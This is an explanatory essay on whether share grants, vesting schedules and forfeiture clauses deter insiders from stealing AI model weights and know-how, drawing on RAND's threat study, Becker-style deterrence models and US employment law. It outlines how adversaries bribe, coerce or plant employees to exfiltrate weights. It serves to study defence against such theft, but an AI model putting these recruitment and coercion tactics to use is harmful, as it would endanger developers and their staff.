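# Financial incentives and insider theft of valuable technology

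## Insiders, model weights and how technology employees are paid

Insider theft is the deliberate taking of an organisation's protected information or property by someone whose job gives them access to it. Employers guard against it with access controls, monitoring and background checks. Pay may also deter it, since an engineer due a few million dollars in shares over the next few years has a lot to lose by getting caught.

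Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are a hard test of that idea, because their most valuable asset is a computer file and share grants have made many of the people who work near it rich. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the number of new paper millionaires in the thousands and predicted that the wealth would reach administrative staff as well as early researchers.

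### Five kinds of insider

Official definitions of an insider are broad. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, even if they left years ago. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers careless and accidental acts as well as malicious ones.

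When considering pay, it helps to define insiders more narrowly, as people whose jobs give them authorised access to the asset, whether as employees, contractors or partners, and to consider only deliberate theft. Financial stakes differ even within this group, because a contractor can have the same access as an employee but own few or no shares in the company.

Whether money could stop insiders from stealing depends heavily on why they steal. This section distinguishes five kinds of insider.

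The most ordinary kind of insider thief is an employee who leaves for a rival or a start-up and takes material along as a head start. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, partly fits this description. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account while still employed, then downloaded it to his own computer shortly before he resigned. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that he began soon after a Chinese AI start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). A California jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, so the same theft can serve both an employee's career and a foreign state.

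Outsiders can also bribe employees. They may simply offer cash for files, but the employee may not realise that a payment is a bribe. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting AI models from theft gives the example of a fee for trying out a new "demo product" that is really a way into the employer's systems.

Other insiders act out of loyalty to a country or a belief that their employer is doing wrong. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, did so because she opposed US policy in Central America. Recruiters can also use a false cause to appeal to an insider's beliefs. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anybody, and so can offer an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast a scheme that supposedly slows it down. The employee then works for a foreign government while believing that he is acting on his own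 ideals.

An insider may also act under threat of violence, prosecution or harm to relatives. The person making the threat can create the leverage. In the usual method RAND describes, they persuade an insider to copy one harmless-looking file, then reveal that the act was serious and threaten to expose the insider unless they provide more. Axios raised a related worry that authoritarian governments would pressure their citizens working at AI companies abroad to spy on their employers.

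The last type of insider is someone an adversary has placed in the firm. The adversary trains a candidate, then helps them get a sensitive job. This costs more than recruiting someone already inside, but RAND notes that many organisations select on similar criteria, so a state can train people long before it chooses a target.

RAND groups paid and ideological helpers under one heading, "bribes and cooperation". That is reasonable for a security team, which has to stop the copying whatever the motive. A study of pay has to separate the two, because someone who would steal for a price is comparing sums of money and a believer may not be. The five kinds overlap, however. A bribed employee becomes a threatened one as soon as the buyer hints at exposure, and motives are hard to establish even afterwards. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, claimed that he did it purely for money,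 but people who knew him suspected other reasons.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and from government. They disagreed widely about espionage techniques but came close to consensus that the risk from insiders is significant and deserves a large effort.

### Model weights and know-how

A modern AI model converts the text a user types into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds these with a vast set of stored numbers to predict what text should come next. The developer sets the stored numbers through training, which means running enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly making slight adjustments to the numbers until the predictions improve. The learned numbers are called the model weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

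Copying a model is attractive because running one costs far less than developing it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). These figures are from 2024 and have since changed, but a thief still avoids the developer's spending on data, research and computing power for training, and pays only for the chips and electricity to run the model.

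Besides the file, a thief needs enough computing power to run it and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation before training fills in the numbers. RAND did not think the architecture would delay a thief for long, since it is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and a capable analyst might work it out from the weights themselves. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

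The file's large size helps the defender. RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than an email attachment. Most staff who use the model also have no need to read the whole file, so a company can let them work through an interface that does not expose it.

Know-how is everything the company has learned about building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, with no single artefact to lock up. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to convey an important technique. Stolen know-how helps the recipient build a comparable model sooner, but they still have to build it, whereas someone who steals the weights has the model itself.

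A criminal case from October 2026 may show how far know-how can tempt someone. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that an OpenAI engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The complaint gives no detail of what he wanted the recordings for, and it was unclear at his first court appearance whether he had a lawyer.

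Ding's 2,000 pages were also know-how. They covered chip designs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, which would help someone build an AI data centre but would not by themselves yield a working model. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief of chip secrets still needs the resources to manufacture hardware, whereas AI innovations are code and can go into use quickly. His point about AI applies most strongly to weights, so lessons from people who stole documents apply only loosely to a person who might steal weights.

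Model weights and know-how can both be trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights that a developer keeps to itself easily fit that definition. Know-how is harder to classify, because engineers who change jobs can properly take their general skills with them, and the parties often dispute which knowledge is general skill and which is a trade secret.

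### Salary, shares and the vesting schedule

Technology companies usually pay employees partly in cash and partly in shares. They pay the salary monthly and have little control over it afterward. The share portion starts as a grant, typically of restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares once the employee has met certain conditions) or options (rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted).

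Vesting is the schedule by which granted shares become the employee's own, commonly over four years. Employees who leave or are dismissed lose their unvested equity, the shares that are not yet theirs. Anthropic's stock units generally vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, which drew on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The units also had a second condition tied to the listing, so employees could not fully vest through service alone while the company was private.

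Many grants also have a first-year cliff, which means that nothing vests until the employee has worked for a minimum time, and then a whole block vests at once. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the usual form, in which the first 25 per cent vests after a year.

Suppose an engineer joins with a grant worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years with a one-year cliff, and the share price stays flat. After the cliff, the unvested part at month *t* is worth $2 million × (1 − *t*/48).

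| Months served | Vested | Unvested, lost on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2.0 million |
| 11 | $0 | $2.0 million |
| 12 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 24 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 36 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 48 | $2.0 million | $0 |

The sum at stake therefore shrinks the longer the engineer stays, while the engineer is probably gaining seniority and access. Employers can offset this with further grants, each on its own schedule. If the share price triples, the $0.5 million still unvested at 36 months becomes $1.5 million, but the vested $1.5 million also becomes $4.5 million, which the engineer keeps after a dismissal unless the employer has some right of clawback (recovery of pay already delivered).

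AI companies have been loosening these terms to recruit staff. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cut its cliff from the standard twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish it. The change was reportedly meant to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly made a similar change in summer 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) noted that the Journal's report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Removing the cliff would modestly reduce the amount at risk in the invented grant. With monthly vesting and no cliff, the engineer would own about $458,000 in shares after eleven months and stand to lose about $1.54 million,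 compared with the full $2 million under the old terms.

Employees who own shares in a private company can't easily turn them into cash, because there is no public market to sell them on. Some companies therefore arrange sales where employees can sell their vested shares. Goldman (2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees were to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in one such sale, at $210 per share. Anthropic completed a much larger sale in April 2026, worth about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

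Anthropic's staff no longer depend on such occasions. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company's shares closed their first trading day at $97.17. Selling is still gradual. IBTimes UK reports that the filing lets eligible holders transfer up to 10 per cent of their covered securities from the first trading day and a further 35 per cent after the company publishes its 2026 results. OpenAI remains private, and Khaleej Times reports that it is considering a listing in 2027.

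The Anthropic filing also gives a rough idea of how much employee wealth is still conditional. On 30 June 2026, the company's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than holders would pay to exercise them, and vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of that. An ordinary dismissal would therefore not have taken away about half of the option wealth. Dividing these totals by headcount would be misleading because the filing does not show how the options are distributed among holders.

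Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so at least four in five had worked there for 21 months or less. On an even four-year schedule, those employees have vested at most 44 per cent of their joining grants. Most of the staff therefore probably have more than half of that first grant still to vest, and a smaller group of early employees probably holds much of the vested wealth.

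### What the question is

Does pay that an employee would lose change the decision to steal, for which kinds of insider, and by how much?

A good test of whether unvested shares deter theft would compare two situations that differ only in the money at risk. It would measure how much less likely an engineer is to steal the weights with $1.5 million of unvested shares at risk than the same engineer with $0.5 million at risk, given the same access and the same chance of getting caught. Comparing well-paid employees with badly paid ones would not show this, because the well paid also tend to be more senior, have access to more valuable things and attract better outside offers.

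There is also no reason to expect the same answer for all five kinds of insider. An engineer who has decided to join a rival will lose the unvested shares whether or not they take any files. Someone whose family is under threat has to weigh the shares against a relative's safety. A person placed in the company by a foreign intelligence service already works for that service, so the shares may matter less to them.

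## How pay could deter theft: the economic argument

The case for deterrence by pay goes back to an essay on crime that Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, published in 1968. In the reprint, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), he assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from using the same time and resources in other ways. On this view, some people become criminals because they stand to gain more or lose less than others, even though their basic motives are the same. An employer can do little about how much a stolen file is worth to a buyer, but it can give employees more to lose if they steal it.

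### The condition for stealing

Suppose a buyer offers an insider a payment *b* for a file. The insider thinks there is a probability *p* that the employer will discover the theft and trace it to them. If that happens, they lose things worth *L* in total, such as unvested shares, future earnings and perhaps their freedom. Suppose also that they have hidden the payment well enough to keep it whatever happens. They gain *b* for certain and lose *L* with probability *p*, so stealing pays if

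*b* > *pL*

The right-hand side is the reservation bribe, the smallest payment for which this insider would steal.

Becker's own formula is more general. He writes the expected utility of an offence as *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *U* measures how much the person values an outcome, *Y* is the income from the offence and *f* is the punishment converted into money. *Y* appears in both terms because the offender keeps the gain even if convicted. If the person values every dollar equally, the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*, which is the condition above in different letters.

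If the authorities can confiscate the bribe, the insider enjoys it only when the theft goes undetected. Stealing then pays if (1 − *p*)*b* > *pL*, or

*b* > *pL*/(1 − *p*)

Confiscation makes little difference when detection is unlikely. It raises the reservation bribe by a quarter if *p* is 0.2, and doubles it if *p* is 0.5.

Becker and his Chicago colleague George Stigler applied this second version to police officers, auditors and other officials who enforce rules. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out how much a government would have to pay such officials to make them refuse bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, gives a simple form of their result. An official earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. If the government detects a bribe, the official loses both the bribe and the job and ends up with *v*. Otherwise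 the official has *b* + *w*. The lowest wage at which honesty is as good as corruption satisfies

*w* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*)

Collecting the terms in *w* gives *pw* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and dividing by *p* gives

*w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The left-hand side is the wage premium, the amount by which the job pays more than the official's next best option. An official will refuse a $100,000 bribe only if the premium is at least $100,000 when the chance of detection is one in two, $400,000 when it is one in five and $1.9 million when it is one in twenty. Using high pay to make up for rare detection is therefore very expensive.

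The premium also goes to officials who would have been honest without it. Becker and Stigler proposed selling the job for an entry fee equal to the value of the premium, so that the official earns only the market wage overall but still has the premium to lose. The government could then spend almost nothing on audits and rely on a very large premium, funded by the entry fee. But Olken points out that a government that collects high entry fees has a reason to dismiss people without cause and sell their jobs again.

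Detection may also depend on how honest everyone else is. Olken supposes that *p* = 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of officials who are corrupt. The premium needed is then a ninth of the bribe if one official in ten is corrupt, but four times the bribe if eight in ten are. A temporary crackdown or pay rise can have lasting effects in this model, because corrupt officials are easier to catch when there are fewer of them. Similarly, at a technology company where staff routinely copy files to personal accounts, one more copy would not stand out.

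### An engineer with a $2 million grant

The engineer in the earlier example, who joined with a $2 million share grant, still has $1.5 million unvested after twelve months. If dismissal would also cost the engineer $0.45 million in future earnings, and they would pay up to $3 million to avoid the legal consequences of getting caught, *L* is $4.95 million. The $3 million covers prison, fines and lawyers, and already allows for the chance that prosecutors never bring charges. If *p* is 0.2, the reservation bribe is 0.2 × $4.95 million, or $0.99 million.

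The table shows how the answer changes with the engineer's situation. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | Reservation bribe if the thief keeps the payment | Reservation bribe if the authorities confiscate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| Same, with the grant doubled | 0.2 | 6.45 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Same, with detection doubled | 0.4 | 4.95 | 1.98 | 3.30 |
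| After 36 months | 0.2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Has already decided to resign | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

If the engineer can keep the payment, doubling the grant adds $0.30 million to the reservation bribe, and doubling the detection probability, *p*, adds $0.99 million. Detection has the larger effect because *p* multiplies everything the engineer could lose, including the legal penalty, whereas a bigger grant increases only one part of *L*. Each extra dollar of unvested shares adds 20 cents to the reservation bribe. To match the effect of doubling *p* with shares alone, the company would need to raise the original grant from $2 million to $8.6 million.

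By month 36 the engineer has only $0.5 million of unvested shares at risk. The extra million at month 12 raises the reservation bribe from $0.79 million to $0.99 million, so it would deter the engineer only if a buyer's offer fell between those two amounts.

An engineer who has already decided to resign will lose the shares and salary either way, so only the legal penalty deters them. Their reservation bribe falls to $0.60 million, and doubling the grant would not change it. Linwei Ding may have been in this position when he downloaded Google's files to his own computer shortly before he resigned. For such a person, *b* is usually the value of the material to them in the new job rather than a bribe.

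The probability in these sums is the engineer's own estimate, so a monitoring system can deter theft only if staff know about it, though a secret one may still catch a thief. The estimate also has to include the chance that the theft will be traced to the right person and proved. Olken makes a similar point about audits of village road projects in Indonesia, where punishment was not necessarily certain even when an audit was.

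### What makes a job costly to lose

The $0.45 million in lost earnings depends on how easily the engineer could find equally good work. Autor (2003), in lecture notes on unemployment, describes the extreme case in which everyone earns the market wage and nobody is unemployed. A dismissed worker would then immediately find another job at the same wage, so dismissal would be no penalty.

One firm could deal with this by paying an efficiency wage, pay above the market rate that is meant to make the job costly to lose. But if every firm does the same, no firm's jobs are better than the others. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz (1984) found that wages across the economy then end up too high for everyone to find a job, and the threat of unemployment makes jobs costly to lose, as the premium did for a single firm. They concluded that some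 unemployment is unavoidable whenever employers can't monitor effort perfectly.

Their theory was about workers who slack off, but it also applies to theft. An AI engineer whom several companies want to hire would lose little from an ordinary dismissal. The engineer could lose more from a dismissal for theft if other employers hear about it, because they may not want to hire a thief. The lost earnings in the example therefore depend partly on whether the employer makes the reason public.

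An employer can also make a job costly to lose by paying people later. Edward Lazear proposed this in a 1979 paper that set out to explain why firms forced people to retire. According to Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021), firms and workers made long-term agreements in which workers at first earned less than the value of what they produced and got the difference back later. Older workers then earned more than they produced, which gave them a reason to stay too long, so the agreement needed a fixed end date.

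Suppose an employee produces $200,000 of value a year and could earn that much anywhere. The firm pays them $160,000 a year for five years and then $240,000 a year for another five. Ignoring interest, the total is the same as if they had earned $200,000 throughout. On the first day they would lose nothing by being dismissed, because the low years and the high years cancel out. After five years they have given up $200,000 and can recover it only by staying. By the start of the tenth year they stand to lose only $40,000, and by the last day almost nothing.

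Lazear later argued that firms and workers may prefer steeply rising pay for its incentives, even if the worker's productivity never rises. His theory implies that deferred pay should be less common where employers can easily see what workers are doing. *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts* (Hutchens, 1987) tested this prediction by looking at repetitive jobs.

Deferred pay is a weaker deterrent at the beginning, when a new employee has not yet given anything up. This may be partly why Akerlof and Katz, in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, found that rising wages can't perfectly replace a deposit paid on the first day. A share grant may avoid this problem because the whole $2 million is unvested when the engineer joins, but if a rival would have made the same grant, the engineer loses only what they could not get elsewhere.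 The $1.5 million in the example is therefore an upper limit, which applies if no other company would compensate the engineer for the forfeited shares.

### Where the argument weakens

The employer and the courts can take only so much from one person. At a detection probability of 0.2, deterring a $10 million offer requires *L* to be $50 million, and few engineers have that much to lose. Even certain detection would not deter the engineer in the example if thieves could keep the money, because the engineer would lose $4.95 million and still be $5.05 million better off. A payment that the authorities are certain to confiscate, however, is worth nothing to the thief. Tracing the money is therefore most useful where detection is already likely.

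The condition *b* > *pL* also treats a one-in-five chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million, though many people would find the gamble worse. Becker showed that if the authorities raise the probability of conviction and cut the punishment enough to keep the expected loss the same, they deter risk-seeking people more and risk-averse people less. He cited studies of seven felonies across US states in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment, and inferred that offenders on balance like risk.

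That inference is weak for engineers. Police statistics on crimes like burglary and robbery describe very different people. Offenders who dislike risk would also show the same pattern if they gave little thought to a distant prison sentence. If engineers at AI companies are cautious with money, a large unvested grant deters them somewhat more than the example implies.

Extra money also matters less to people who are already rich. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose two engineers each have $1.5 million in unvested shares, which are all they would lose if caught, and a 20% chance of getting caught. The first has $1 million in other wealth, and the second has $20 million in vested shares. If they valued each dollar equally, both would steal for anything above $300,000. With logarithmic utility, the first would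 need more than about $393,000 and the second more than about $309,000. The difference is small because wealth makes losing the shares less painful but also makes the bribe less attractive.

Wealth matters much more when one side of the choice isn't money. Suppose a prison term is as bad as losing half of everything a person owns. With logarithmic utility, only doubling their wealth would make up for it, which takes $2 million if they have $2 million and $20 million if they have $20 million. Becker also noted that prison costs more to people who could earn more outside. A rich engineer is therefore harder to bribe, as long as they believe prison is a real possibility. But if an engineer steals for a cause, wealth makes the threat of forfeiting pay a weaker deterrent. Forfeiting $1.5 million would hurt the richer of the two engineers only about a thirteenth as much as the other, while the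 satisfaction of serving the cause need not shrink as they get richer. At a company like Anthropic, where early employees probably hold much of the vested wealth, unvested shares may do least to deter the longest-serving staff who believe in such a cause.

Becker's theory allows for such motives, since he counted "psychic" income as part of the gain from an offence. Let *m* be the monetary value that an insider places on the act of stealing itself. The insider steals if *b* + *m* > *pL*, so the reservation bribe becomes *pL* − *m*. An engineer who hates the idea of betraying colleagues might have an *m* of −$5 million. With the other figures from the example, they would refuse any bribe below $5.99 million. An engineer who would pay $2 million for someone else to have the weights would steal them without a bribe.

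Doubling the grant adds $0.30 million in both cases but changes neither decision unless there is a very large bribe. Pay matters for people whose other reasons leave them nearly undecided about stealing, and most employees are probably far from undecided. A threatened insider can be described in the same way, with *m* as the harm they would avoid by obeying. But putting a price on a threat to a child's life explains very little.

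Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, in *Monitoring Motivation and Management*, call the economists' picture of employees making such calculations the "rational cheater model" and note that human resource practitioners and many non-economists are sceptical of it. Some of that doubt is about whether employees work out probabilities, and some is about whether treating them as potential cheats makes them behave worse.

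### Why firms monitor if bonds are cheaper

If a small chance of losing a lot deters theft as well as a large chance of losing a little, an employer should choose whichever is cheaper. Detection costs money, while a threatened loss costs almost nothing if nobody steals. Becker saw that, for offenders indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to make conviction extremely rare and the punishment extremely heavy. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm described this as hanging tax evaders with probability zero. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1990), in *Why Do Firms Monitor Workers?*, accept the logic but call it "wildly inaccurate" as a description of how governments enforce the law.

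The same four economists had asked why employers don't behave this way either, although employers have more freedom than governments to set their own penalties. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, imagine that each worker hands over a bond, a deposit that the firm returns at the end of the period unless it catches the worker shirking or stealing. Call the bond *B*, the wage *w* and the wage available elsewhere *r*, and set the gain from shirking at 1. An honest worker ends up with *w* + *B*. A worker who shirks gets 1 for certain, plus *w* + *B* if the firm fails to notice and *r* if it does notice. Honesty is at least as good if

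*w* + *B* ≥ 1 + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *B*) + *pr*

which simplifies to *p*(*w* + *B* − *r*) ≥ 1. This is the earlier condition again, with the bond and any wage premium making up the loss.

The firm returns the bond to every honest worker, so a larger bond costs it nothing. Its cheapest plan is to spend nothing on monitoring, pay the market wage *r* and demand a bond of at least 1/*p* times the gain from the offence, where *p* is the small chance that ordinary management would uncover the offence anyway. If that chance were 1 per cent and the gain were $10,000, the bond would have to be at least $1 million.

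Real firms do almost the reverse, monitoring workers widely and rarely requiring explicit deposits. Dickens and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and that American businesses spent roughly $12 billion a year on security. Bank of America had 20 people and a budget of about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Most companies looked at every expense claim at least briefly, rather than checking a few and punishing cheats severely. Estimates of employee theft still ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year. Lang, one of Dickens's colleagues, concluded that bonds must be costly in some way, because otherwise nobody would monitor workers to stop them shirking.

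One possible drawback of large bonds is that a firm will sometimes seize one from an innocent worker, and people who dislike risk will want higher wages to accept that danger. Careful monitoring would then protect innocent workers. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this explains much. A firm needs only a detection method that doesn't accuse innocent people, even if it rarely catches guilty ones. Workers also often oppose computer monitoring, even where it is more accurate.

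Workers may also lack the cash for a large deposit, but that wouldn't explain why firms rarely take a smaller deposit that new employees could afford, or pay them nothing at first.

A more serious difficulty is that the firm may keep the bond dishonestly. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) explain that an employment agreement that a court can't fully enforce works only if each side knows that the other is keeping to it. Arvan adds that a firm's gain from seizing its workers' bonds grows without limit as it hires more people, while its gain from staying honest does not. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity would not solve the problem, since an employer could still threaten to declare a bond forfeited unless the worker accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues agree that this problem limits bonds, but they don't accept that it is the main limit for most employers. If it were, large firms with good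 reputations could take bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but they pay higher wages.

The law restricts bonds as well. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that makes someone pay much more than the harm they caused, and a bond has to be that large if detection is rare and the offence is minor. Courts have traditionally treated dismissal more leniently, even when the worker loses seniority pay worth more than the damage, which helps explain why employers rely on the threat of dismissal. Unvested shares have a similar advantage over a cash deposit, and they don't require the employee to have savings. The legal objection is weaker for theft of model weights than for petty theft, because the harm from losing the weights could easily exceed anything an engineer could forfeit.

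Dickens and colleagues think the most important limit is people's sense of fairness. Managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offence, so they may not enforce a harsh rule. Honest employees may take a demand for a bond as a sign of distrust and work less willingly. Threatening every employee to deter a few could lose a company more in goodwill than it saves by preventing theft.

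A large penalty can also work against an employer once somebody has broken a rule. Stigler had objected that if the punishment for stealing $10 is death, a thief might as well steal $10,000. Dickens and colleagues reply that a firm could take more of the bond for more serious offences. Dismissal doesn't allow for that, because an employee dismissed for copying one forbidden file loses all their unvested shares, just as they would for copying the weights. After the first file, the shares no longer deter anything worse. A blackmailer could even use the threat of losing them to pressure the employee, as in RAND's example of the harmless-looking file.

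Monitoring may have purposes besides deterrence. In *A Theory of Monitoring and Internal Labor Markets*, Bose and Lang consider a firm that notices when a worker fails to handle a problem, but notices when a worker handles one well only if it is monitoring them. Such a firm monitors some people in less sensitive jobs to learn whom it can trust with harder ones. An AI company could have the same reason to observe new staff before giving them access to weights, and a bond would not provide that information.

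If people are queuing for jobs that pay above the market rate, the employer could recover the premium by charging an entry fee, as Becker and Stigler suggested. Dickens and colleagues argue that firms seldom do this because fees would make it harder to recruit good people quickly, and because most people think it unfair to auction a job. They also argue that employees' loyalty may depend on what an employer has already done for them as well as on what they stand to lose. If so, vested shares could discourage theft in a way that *b* > *pL* leaves out. An engineer whom the company has already made rich might feel some obligation to it, even though dismissal would not take the money away.

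## What vesting, forfeiture and clawback put at risk

An employee's wealth from company shares takes three forms: unvested shares, vested shares the employee has not sold, and cash from shares already sold. The employer's power over this wealth weakens from each form to the next.

If the share price triples over three years, the engineer with the $2 million grant has $1.5 million unvested and $4.5 million vested. In this example, the engineer has sold $1.5 million of the vested shares and still holds $3 million. The table shows the usual position in the United States, though contracts vary.

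| Layer | After a resignation | After dismissal on suspicion | After a proven theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares, $1.5 million | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Vested shares, $3 million | Kept, unless a valid contract term lets the company take them | Kept, unless the company can show "cause" under such a term | At risk from contract terms and from a lawsuit |
| Cash, $1.5 million | Kept, unless a valid repayment term applies | Kept, with the same exception | At risk from repayment terms and from a lawsuit |

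### Unvested shares

Unvested shares are the easiest for an employer to take, because it can dismiss an employee without proving wrongdoing. This is called "at will" employment, and it applies in most of the United States, including California. OpenAI dismissed Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room, before any court had ruled on the allegation.

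California law strongly protects wages, but not shares that an employee has yet to earn. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker had taken part of his pay in restricted shares and resigned before they vested. The state's Supreme Court held that he had not earned them, so the bank did not have to pay him for them.

The earlier condition for stealing used one probability, *p*, for every loss. But the engineer is more likely to lose the unvested shares than the other two layers, because they can be lost on suspicion alone, whereas the company usually needs proof to take the rest. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will suspect the engineer and a 10 per cent chance that it will prove the theft, and that the engineer loses all three layers if it does. The expected loss is $0.45 million from the unvested shares (0.3 × $1.5 million) and $0.45 million from the other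 two layers (0.1 × $4.5 million), so the unvested quarter of the grant deters theft as much as the other three quarters.

### Vested shares and the OpenAI dispute

Vested options are easier to lose than vested shares. Many plans cancel vested options immediately if the company dismisses the holder for cause, which contracts usually define to include theft and serious breaches of confidentiality. Someone who leaves on ordinary terms often has about three months to exercise their vested options.

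Employees can avoid this danger by exercising early, if they can afford the exercise price and any tax. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options was $2.89 a share, according to IBTimes UK. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported a closing share price of $88.30 on 20 November, so an option at the average exercise price was worth about $85. While Anthropic was private, employees who exercised might have owed tax on shares they could not sell. Now that it is listed, they can sell some shares to cover the tax, which makes it easier to exercise early.

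Private companies often keep a right to repurchase a former employee's vested shares. If they pay the market price, the employee loses only future growth. Some contracts set a much lower price after a dismissal for cause, such as the price the employee originally paid, so the employee may lose almost all of the shares' value. These repurchase rights usually end when the company goes public. A private company can also exclude former employees from its share sales, which can leave them with valuable shares and no way to sell them.

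In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Employees who left were also not allowed to reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently resigned, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

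Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. He said he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers over the equity. She also reported that the company had warned a departing employee they could not join future share sales without signing. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

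An employer that can take away a worker's equity may use that power for its own ends. The same problem limits bonds, which are deposits that a worker would forfeit for misconduct. OpenAI's terms put at risk the vested equity of people who wanted to criticise the company, and Kokotajlo's refusal of those terms suggests that even a very large forfeiture may not sway someone who acts on principle. A developer that now wrote a harsh forfeiture clause for thieves would have to persuade staff that it would never use the clause against critics. If OpenAI's assurance also covers people dismissed for theft, the company would have to go to court to take their vested equity.

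### Leaving for a rival

Some contracts make employees forfeit shares or other pay if they join a competitor. These forfeiture-for-competition clauses resemble non-compete agreements, which forbid employees from taking such jobs, but Delaware's courts treat the two very differently.

The first of two important rulings concerned Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial services partnership that withheld payments from six former partners who it said had joined competitors. Delaware's Court of Chancery decided that the firm owed them nearly $9 million, according to JD Supra. It had reviewed whether the forfeiture clause was reasonable, as it would for a non-compete. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2024. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024) explains that the judges did not review the clause's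 reasonableness because they considered it neither a non-compete nor a fixed penalty for breach of contract. The judges also thought the partners had benefited from the bargain while at the firm and should keep to it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

It was unclear whether the same rule applied to ordinary employees. Robert Rutledge had been a plant manager at LKQ Corporation for over a decade, and the company had given him restricted stock units on condition that he would forfeit the benefits if he left for a competitor. A federal appeals court asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether the Cantor Fitzgerald ruling applied outside partnerships, and the court held in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024) that it did. According to Debevoise (2024), the court did not distinguish between benefits that an employee had yet to receive and those the company had already paid out. The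 appeals court then sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether Rutledge had broken the agreement, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

Delaware's rule can therefore cover all three layers, but it applies to people who leave voluntarily, so an employer that dismisses someone on suspicion can't rely on it.

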